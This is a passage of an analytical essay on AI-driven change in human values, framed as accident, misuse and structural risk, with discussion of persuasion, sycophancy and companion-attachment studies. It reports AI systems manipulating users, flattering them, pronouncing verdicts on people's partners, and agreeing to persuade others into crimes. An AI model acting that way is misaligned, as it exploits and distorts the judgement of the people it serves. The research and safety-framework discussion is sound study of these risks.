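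Jakesch and colleagues considered several explanations, including that people infer what they think partly from what they do, so someone who has just written a defence of social media may conclude that they approve of it. A larger study from some of the same researchers, published in March 2026, suggests that this cannot be the full explanation. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the study involved more than 2,500 people, who wrote about questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

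Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the researchers also told participants, before or after the task, that the AI was biased, and that their opinions shifted anyway.

These are changes in opinion on particular issues, which can happen without a change in values, and the 2023 study surveyed participants shortly after they wrote. The experiments are also weak evidence about accidents, because the researchers slanted the assistants on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may be "opinionated by accident", but they did not measure how often that happens.

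*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that nobody had slanted. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph for each person, working from a numerical rating, bullet points or the person's own text. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their views, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

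About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. The three models mostly distorted people's views in the same direction. Writers generally said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme, yet they chose paragraphs that did. Warning a new group of writers about the problem did not change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

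This experiment measured how writers came across to readers, not whether the writers came to agree with the stronger opinions they had approved. Given the earlier results, some of them may have. If so, it is hard to say what went wrong, because the model wrote a clear paragraph for someone who could have corrected it and was pleased with the result. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Röttger and colleagues also trained a separate model to select less distorted paragraphs, which reduced the unwanted distortions, but users accepted the text less often.

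### Users who ask for a verdict

People also go to chatbots for moral judgements. The study by Sharma and colleagues that supplied the earlier forest example covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They counted a conversation as having potential for distorted value judgements if the user handed moral questions over to the AI. They rated the potential mild if the user occasionally asked for its opinion, moderate if the user regularly relied on it to decide what was right, and severe if the user told it that they trusted nobody else's ethical guidance.

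One Claude model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a comparison with human judges, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the study's four authors, puts the rate of severe cases at about one conversation in 2,100. Moderate and severe cases together came to 7,883, or roughly one conversation in 190. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers treat as a conservative figure, there would be about 48,000 severe cases a day.

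In most of these cases, Claude judged somebody's character. Users described a quarrel with a partner and asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them the partner was toxic or narcissistic, and sometimes that they should leave. Users rarely argued with these judgments. Someone who accepts enough of them might come to value self-protection over patience in relationships without ever considering the question directly.

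The study found no case in that week in which a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted, though it found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs and that others had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it. The researchers caution that they could detect distorted value judgements only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. This is a serious limitation for our purposes, because a person whose values had changed completely would probably see nothing to regret. The method is therefore most likely to miss the deepest changes.

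The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements got a thumbs up more often than average. In the few where a user's value judgements did appear to have become distorted, ratings were below average, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of distortion. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the ratings show no sign that people disliked having a chatbot decide moral questions for them, and we would expect some sign if they did.

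Developers use ratings like these to build preference models, which predict what answers people will like and help to train the next system. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would encourage Claude to take over people's judgements. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do so, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to select among them. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement changed little when there were more answers to select from. Training with this preference model would apparently have neither made the problem much worse nor removed it.

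Some of this behaviour is accidental in the ordinary sense. Anthropic says that AI systems are trained to give balanced advice on such questions, so a confident diagnosis of someone's absent husband is a failure. But it also says that reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because users voluntarily gave up their own judgement, rather than being passively manipulated, and Claude went along with it. To behave better, Claude would sometimes have to decline to answer a question that an adult wanted answered, which many people would also consider a fault.

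### When there is no fault to find

The advice assistant is a clearer case of the same problem. Suppose its developers wanted it to give honest, useful answers, and it did. Inspectors could read a million conversations without finding one they would change, even though ten million people had come to put their careers above their families. Under the accident test, an accident requires unintended behaviour, so this would not count as one, however strongly those people might object to the change on reflection.

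Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, expect much of AI's influence on people to be like this. Their paper proposes a theory but does not test it. They describe how routine and often harmless conversations could gradually change what people believe, how confident they feel and when they are ready to act. A user asks questions that reflect what they already think, and the AI adapts its answers to the user, who over time considers fewer alternatives. In their view, more accurate answers would not remove the danger, because it does not come from errors. They recommend teaching people to notice when they keep asking the same question in different words, which may be good advice, although training the people harmed is not the usual response to an accident.

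Widening the test to cover unintended effects as well as unintended behaviour would classify the advice assistant's case as an accident, but it would make the category too broad. The role of railways in starting the First World War would also count as an accident, since nobody built them for that purpose. The category would include most structural risks, and people could no longer use it to identify what to fix.

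Google DeepMind's more recent division of accidents into misalignment and mistakes does not settle the classification either. In the example with two plans, the assistant is not misaligned, because it is not knowingly defying its developer, who may have asked it to satisfy the user's later preferences. It also has not clearly made a mistake, because it may have correctly predicted everything that will happen to the user, and whether that counts as harm depends on which set of weights we use.

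The label "accident" also becomes less accurate as developers learn more. In early 2025 OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not foreseen what short-term ratings would do to GPT-4o. A company that trained a model in the same way today would know about that episode and about the ratings in the Claude study. On the legal scale described earlier, a change in its users' values would be closer to recklessness than to an accident. But the company wouldn't be trying to change what anyone cares about, so the change would not be a clear case of misuse either.

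## Misuse: value change as someone's aim

Suppose the company behind the advice assistant had noticed that career-minded customers buy more of its services and had secretly instructed the assistant to make work sound more rewarding than family life. The same ten million people would change their ranking, but this time the company would have intended it. This counts as misuse because the fall would not have happened if the company had behaved better.

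Calling something misuse means claiming both that someone used AI to change other people's values and that doing so was wrong. The second claim is easy to defend here because the company kept its instruction secret. By Ammann's standard, the change would be illegitimate because people can't stop or redirect a change that is hidden from them. If the company had announced on the first day that its assistant would encourage ambition, its aim would have been the same, but it would be much harder to say what it had done wrong.

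### Intentional corruption

Wei Dai's 2018 post treated deliberate corruption of values as a separate problem from accidental corruption. He expected a world with many AI systems, some with goals that nobody intended and others loyal to different owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values toward whatever suited the owner, even if those people lost more than the owner gained. Only manipulation by the loyal systems belongs under misuse. If a system manipulated people for its own goals, no person would have aimed at the result, so it would count as an accident under the older division of risks.

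Humans already change each other's values deliberately. Dai gave Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples. He thought people often protect themselves from human manipulators by checking their instincts and reasoning against each other, but that this would probably fail against an AI that searched harder for weaknesses.

He also thought that attack would be easier than defence. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the intended value or has started doing things that benefit the manipulator, so manipulation is relatively easy for an AI system to learn. An assistant protecting its user would have to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how anyone could teach it to do that. It could instead cut the user off from all outside contact, including other humans, who might be repeating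 what somebody's AI had told them. But people need other people's arguments to develop morally, so this would also do a good deal of damage.

Dai saw another imbalance between people with simple goals and people who are unsure what matters. Suppose a man cares only about growing his company, while a woman has many values and does not know how to weigh her duty to her parents against her work. The man's AI can protect him by rejecting any argument that might change his goal, and he can tell it exactly what to persuade others of. The woman's AI has to let some arguments through, because she wants to learn from the good ones. In a contest over other people's values, the man has the advantage, even if the woman is wiser to be unsure.

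A commenter asked why Dai singled out the corruption of values, since rival AI systems could do other damage, for instance in an arms race, and thought it more important to avoid such a rivalry. Dai replied that AI systems might end the rivalry by merging on agreed terms, but that the terms would reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If people with simple goals had been winning the contest over values, the terms would favour them.

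### AI against debaters and canvassers

Dai had no experiments to draw on, but there is now good evidence on how well AI persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. They then discussed the position by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

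The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved people 4.6 points further. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points. AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

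The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and counting only the accurate claims made the prediction worse.

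In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had found sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that these can be unrelated to effects on attitudes. Measuring attitudes or behaviour would not necessarily reveal a change in values.

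In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the people from the fourth experiment got a new bonus to share, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those people gave.

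The experiments measured opinions, and the way AI changed those opinions suggests that most people's values stayed the same. As in the forest example, many factual claims together can change which policy people support without changing their values. The change in opinion also shrank by about 85% within a year, so it does not look like a new value. But the conversations were short, and the researchers leave open whether repeated ones would sustain or increase the effect.

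The results partly support Dai's view that attack is easier than defence. Persuasion is so easy to score that the researchers have withheld most of their transcripts, in part because someone could train a more persuasive model on them. However, the score that is easy to collect measures a person's opinion a minute after the conversation, and a system trained on it might learn to produce agreement that mostly wears off. To train for lasting changes in values, a manipulator would have to wait months to see whether each attempt had worked. Most people couldn't practically do this, but a company whose customers talk to its assistant every day for five years could.

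Defence looks as hard as Dai feared. People whose partner had made many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Slowing the AI down reduced its influence and didn't require anyone to separate manipulation from honest argument, but it also deprived people of accurate information. The title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that education might be another defence. But if such lessons work by making people warier of everything an AI tells them, they will also make people less receptive to good arguments.

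### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg's participants knew they had signed up to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to the advice assistant with its secret instruction. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

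Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Most people would call the covert chatbot misuse and few would object to the open conversation, but the covert chatbot's effect was about a tenth as large in standard deviations.

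The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) argues similarly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if anyone with a campaign to run can use a superhuman persuader, we should expect to see the results. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them.

This is reassuring about covert attempts to change opinions, but less so about values. People probably mention a given economic policy to a chatbot only now and then, so the covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue. A chatbot may have more chances to influence values, because family and career come up whenever someone asks about a job offer, a house move or a difficult Christmas. But values are more durable than opinions about economic policy, so if eight weeks barely changed the opinions, the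 same period might change values even less.

Very small effects could still matter if they lasted. Five years contain about 32 eight-week periods, so the assistant could produce the whole ten-point fall by lowering the share of people who put family first by about 0.3 percentage points in each period, as long as the shifts added up. That is less than a third of the effect that Velez and colleagues found, and it would be hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that each shift would mostly fade, although their participants, unlike regular users of an assistant, did not return to the persuader.

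### What the rules prohibit or measure

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules about manipulation, but none of them uses a change in values as its test. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans, among other things, AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The distortion must seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so regulators don't always have to prove what a company intended.

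The assistant's secret instruction could well count as a deceptive technique. Article 5's other conditions would be harder to show. It is about individual decisions, such as taking a job in another city, whereas a change in values may show up only as a slight shift across thousands of decisions. Regulators would also have to argue that putting one's career first is a significant harm, which many of the people affected would deny.

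The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to look for the danger earlier, by assessing their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. "Strategic" suggests that someone has a plan, so the code fits deliberate corruption better than drift.

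Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also focuses on what a model can do. It lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

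Google argues against very costly security for models that reach this threshold, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is reasonable for scams or propaganda that people can see. A change in values is slower still, but people are less likely to notice it, and those whose values have changed may see no reason to defend themselves. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for significant but less than severe harms, but Google has not yet defined one for manipulation.

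Google DeepMind had to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion before it could measure manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject.

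Google DeepMind ran nine studies with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that Gemini used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when researchers told it to manipulate people. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it used such tactics in 8.8% of its responses and still changed some people's beliefs. How often Gemini tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a company that counted only manipulative tactics could miss a good deal of influence.

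These studies covered public policy, money and health. King says the company is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, which are closer to values. One difficulty is that a successful experiment would change some participants' values.

Google's latest large model does not seem to be near the threshold for harmful manipulation. The company's October 2026 summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, names three thresholds the model might be approaching, and this one is not among them. AI can beat champion debaters without reaching the threshold, which requires severe harm as well as skill. Other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, lists it among the model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

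OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in four categories, one of which was persuasion. In April 2025 it removed that category and said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. These measures make sense if the danger comes from a few people with bad intentions, but they are less useful against a company that changes its own customers' values through its product, because the company would have to investigate itself.

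### Aims that are hard to call wrong

Many people try to change other people's values without doing anything wrong. A church that openly uses a chatbot to win converts does this, and so does a campaign against eating meat. If every deliberate attempt counted as misuse, parenting and teaching would be similarly wrong. Misuse therefore has to exclude honest advocacy, however effective it becomes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with the best AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case, though they add that cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with rich ones. An honest campaign could in principle change a country's values within a few years just by having a much better advocate than its opponents, and there would be no wrongdoer to restrain.

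Sometimes people ask AI to change their own values. For example, a woman who thinks she lacks ambition might ask her AI assistant to talk her into wanting a career, every morning for a year. If it works, she may be delighted, though her old friends may be sorry. To call this misuse, we would have to say either that she wronged herself or that the assistant should have refused. But refusing would deny her the control over her own values that Ammann's standard is meant to protect.

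Requests to persuade somebody else are easier to judge, at least at the extremes. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes a test, first released in August 2025, of whether models will try to persuade people on topics ranging from whether cake is better than pie to whether to join a terrorist group. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade another person to commit one. GPT and Claude models later improved, while Gemini got worse. Developers can teach a model to refuse terrorist recruitment. But if a man wants help convincing his sister that her career matters more than looking after their mother, his request is much closer to the cake and pie end of the range, and it would be strange for the model to refuse.

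Developers also influence people when they decide how their own models should behave. Some publish these decisions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. Suppose the advice company openly decides that its assistant should encourage independence, because it considers that good advice. The company is choosing the assistant's values, and it knows that this will also affect users' values. Such a known side effect is one step below intent on the legal scale described earlier. Publishing the decision makes the change more legitimate for users who read the document and could switch to another assistant, but most people don't read such documents.

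The company could not avoid the problem just by telling the assistant to stay neutral. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue aloud with a chatbot. A chatbot given no side to take still moved opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a control group. One of the two chatbots that argued for a side moved them by 0.38 points in the opposite direction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could also tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Every developer must make such decisions, so making them cannot in itself be misuse.

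Intent may make little difference to the effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. When researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the AI keep giving relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable loss of effect. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. Someone who saw only the change in beliefs could not have told whether anyone intended it.

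The category also fails when many people have aims but nobody aims at the overall result. Suppose 200 businesses use AI to sell things to the same 100 million people. A recruitment site makes promotion sound exciting, a meal service praises customers who are too busy to cook, and a care home reassures people that their parents will be happier there. Each business lowers the share of people who put family first by 0.05 percentage points, or 50,000 people, so together they lower it by ten points. Each business wanted to influence its customers, but none wanted a country that cares less about family. If one of them had stopped, the share would still have fallen by 9.95 points.

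## Structure: value change that no single actor could prevent

The 200 businesses that each made people care slightly less about family fit neither of the older categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective for cases like this. They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, instead of asking what set the avalanche off. If many skiers cross a steep slope, stopping one of them does little to prevent an avalanche.

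By their test, a risk is structural if it would stay basically the same even if one actor behaved differently. The advice company's case meets this test only if rival assistants had the same effect.

The result also depends on who counts as an actor. A parliament is a single actor that could order every company to change its assistant. Since Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation, they presumably mean actors who are subject to the incentives, such as companies and engineers. They point out that competing countries have no higher authority to regulate them.

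### Incentives that change people, and incentives that change AI

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, AI can affect structure by changing the incentives people face, and structure can affect AI by changing how people build and use it.

Their examples of AI's effect on structure include monopolies, if AI favours big companies, and loss of privacy, if it makes personal data more profitable. Values could also change in this way. Suppose the advice assistant makes ambitious employees so productive that employers begin to expect the same hours and output from everyone. A man who has never used the assistant keeps leaving work at five to cook for his children and keeps missing promotions. After a few years he decides that he was lazy, and brings up his children to put work first.

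An inspector who read every conversation with the assistant would find no trace of this man. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone describe a group of "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, though the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. Such changes are also hard to detect by experiment. A study comparing the assistant's users with non-users would underestimate the assistant's effect, because it would count this man as a non-user even though his values had changed too.

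Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of how structure affects AI is the 2018 Uber crash. The engineers who switched off the emergency brake were worried about competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

OpenAI faced similar pressure over the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When OpenAI tested several candidate versions on some of its users, they preferred the one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too eager to validate people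 and keep them talking.

OpenAI alone could have prevented the release by listening to its own staff, so the release doesn't pass the structural test. The events that followed are better evidence of structural pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

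ChatGPT had made some people attached to it, which then gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make it warmer again. The article shows how users' new wants can become part of the pressure on a developer, though it does not show that anyone's values changed.

Others expect the pressure to continue. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) predicts that, without stricter regulation, companies will keep making overly agreeable chatbots as long as agreeing with people prolongs conversations. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thinks competition will push firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harms are likely.

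### An invented game with two companies

A simple game with invented numbers shows why one company's restraint can fail. Companies A and B both sell AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends. Each can add a feature that deepens users' attachment, such as having the companion sound hurt when someone logs off.

If neither company adds the feature, each earns, say, $3 million a month. If only one adds it, that company wins customers from its rival and earns $4 million, while the rival earns $1 million. If both add it, neither wins customers from the other, and each earns only $2 million because many users resent the feature and pay less.

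| Earnings of A, then B | B refrains | B adds the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adds the feature | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A earns 3 by refraining too or 4 by adding the feature. If B adds it, A earns 1 by refraining or 2 by adding it too. A does better by adding the feature in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both add it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had refrained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies adding the feature is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither could do better by changing its own choice alone.

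Now suppose A's managers remove the feature out of concern for their users. A's earnings fall from 2 to 1, and B's rise from 2 to 4. If each company had 5 million users and 3 million of A's switch to B, then 8 million of the 10 million users still have a companion that sounds hurt when they log off, and A protects the other 2 million for as long as it can stay in business.

That is a fifth of all users, which is not negligible. But if there were twenty companies of equal size, and the one that removed the feature lost the same proportion of its users, it would protect only 2% of all users. Whether a risk is structural is therefore partly a matter of degree. Blame also becomes harder to assign as the number of companies grows, a problem that the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell call diffusion of responsibility.

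A rule that applied to both companies would work better. Adding the feature earns a company 1 more than refraining, whatever its rival does, so a fine of 1.5 for adding it would make refraining the better choice. Each company would then earn 3 instead of 2, so both might even lobby for the fine.

The real market seems to be moving in the direction the game predicts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion or showing personal interest in the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Competition may not be the only reason. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers rely too much on ratings of single conversations, in which friendly models do best. If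 that is the whole explanation, each company could correct the mistake by itself, and the trend would be closer to an accident.

Competition can also benefit users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that when several AI providers have different faults, users can end up about as well off as if they had a perfectly aligned model, though its analysis is highly stylised. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that when each provider has to treat all users the same way, some equilibria leave everyone very badly off. When providers can tailor their models to each user, every user does nearly as well as a benchmark in every equilibrium, provided that some mix of the providers' interests comes close to that user's own. That condition would probably fail in the companion market if every company were paid for attachment, because no mix of their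 interests would include a user's interest in logging off.

### If users come to approve

The game is seriously limited as a model of value change because it assumes that users' preferences stay the same, although the feature exists to change how people feel. Most economic models make the same assumption. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) mentions only a few exceptions, in behavioural economics and decision theory, that explain how preferences might change.

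Both companies earned only 2 because users resented the feature. Suppose that after two years most users have come to think a companion should sound hurt when they leave, because a real friend would. They now pay gladly and say in surveys that they are satisfied. Each company earns 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would have earned if both had refrained, so the figures no longer show the loss that made the game a trap.

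A fine of 1.5 would also stop working. If B keeps the feature, A now earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 by keeping it and 1 by removing it, so A keeps it. The same fine would have prevented the change at the beginning, but two years later it would take a fine of more than 2.5 to make A remove the feature while B kept it. The companies would no longer lobby for a fine, and many of their customers would probably oppose one.

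Value change is a problem for the remedies that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose. They are hopeful about international agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, because competitors who share a risk can all gain by reducing it. Nobody came to prefer a thinner ozone layer, but when values do change, the shared gain can disappear, at least as the people involved see it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. One of its examples is people neglecting more genuine relationships because of AI companions. In the game, though, fewer people want to act each month, so waiting makes action less likely.

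Some traps stay visible, however, because the people in them still dislike the result. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, users wanted $59 to give up their TikTok accounts for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, while everyone else stayed on. But users would have paid an average of $28 for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for all of them to leave Instagram. Many used the platforms mainly for fear of missing out.

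Judged only by how much students wanted to keep their own accounts, the platforms appeared to make them better off. The trap became visible when students were also asked about everyone leaving together. That question worked because they could still imagine preferring a world without the platforms. If years of use had changed that preference, the same question might have revealed no trap.

Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence on whether AI companions change what people want. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap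 had shrunk to 4 points.

Yet at the end of the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with the colder ones. Among people who had talked with the AI only once, a month earlier, the version made no detectable difference. The relationship-seeking versions also had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one extra person showed this pattern.

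These results support only part of the objection to the game. People did come to want the product more, so a company that measured demand would see a success. But they enjoyed it less over time, so a survey of enjoyment would still show that something was wrong. Four weeks is also too short to tell whether they would eventually approve of their new wants. And wanting AI companionship is not yet a change in values, because someone may want to talk to a chatbot every evening and still think human friends matter more.

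If users came to approve fully of the change, the structural account would still explain why it happened, because the companies' initial incentives would be the same. But the result would count as a trap only if judged by the users' original values.

### A category or a perspective

The game treats structural risk as a kind of risk, with its own causes and remedies. Clarke and Whittlestone see structure as a perspective on any risk, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They would instead ask how much the structural causes of a given risk matter, and how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

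On this view, the Uber crash was structural and also partly an accident. Likewise, researchers may release a language model to advance their reputations, which is a structural cause, and someone may then misuse it to spread misinformation. Clarke and Whittlestone also accept that some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one of their examples, competent companies gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind.

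Value change can be accidental, the result of misuse, or structural, and a single case can fit more than one of these descriptions. The GPT-4o update was an accident, but it was also partly structural. If the advice company had secretly promoted ambition because its rivals were doing so, that would have been misuse and also partly structural. If every company had offered honest advice that people wanted, and values had shifted anyway, the change would have been purely structural.

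Treating structure as a perspective on every risk is more accurate than treating it as a category, but it makes classification less useful. If every risk has a structural side, the label does not separate value change from anything else. The danger of treating structure as a category is that an organisation can set the whole category aside. Google DeepMind leaves structural risks out of its plan, partly because it expects that solving them may require a broader political discussion. That is reasonable for a technical plan, but it could also leave out the structural side of problems the plan does cover. For example, fixing a chatbot trained to please users may require both better training methods and a market that rewards the company for using them.

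### Krueger's objection and the scale of fault

David Krueger, who also led the study of the simulated news recommender, objects more strongly to the older categories in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). He thinks most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is structural, like climate change. In his view, calling a disaster an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to cause it. He thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

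Several readers defended the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents, for example when someone drives with their eyes closed on a dare and hits a shop. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the word that excused people. He said everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blames Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds as if nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. He later explained that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

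The five-level legal scale mentioned earlier offers more than two. Krueger's post includes a similar slide, which he adapted from Henry Ashton, a researcher on legal intent and algorithms. Applied to the advice company, the five levels look like this:

| Level of fault | What the company wanted or knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted users to put work first because they would buy more |
| Known side effect | Its surveys showed the fall, and it carried on for other reasons |
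| Recklessness | Its staff warned that a fall was possible, and it took the chance |
| Negligence | It never checked, although it should have known of the danger |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the fall |

Ten million people change their ranking in every row. The scale improves on a simple choice between accident and misuse because it includes companies that know what they are doing to people but don't want it. Lawyers call knowingly causing a side effect "oblique intent". According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), the law often treats it as no less culpable than direct intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that, without such a concept, people can dismiss unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects.

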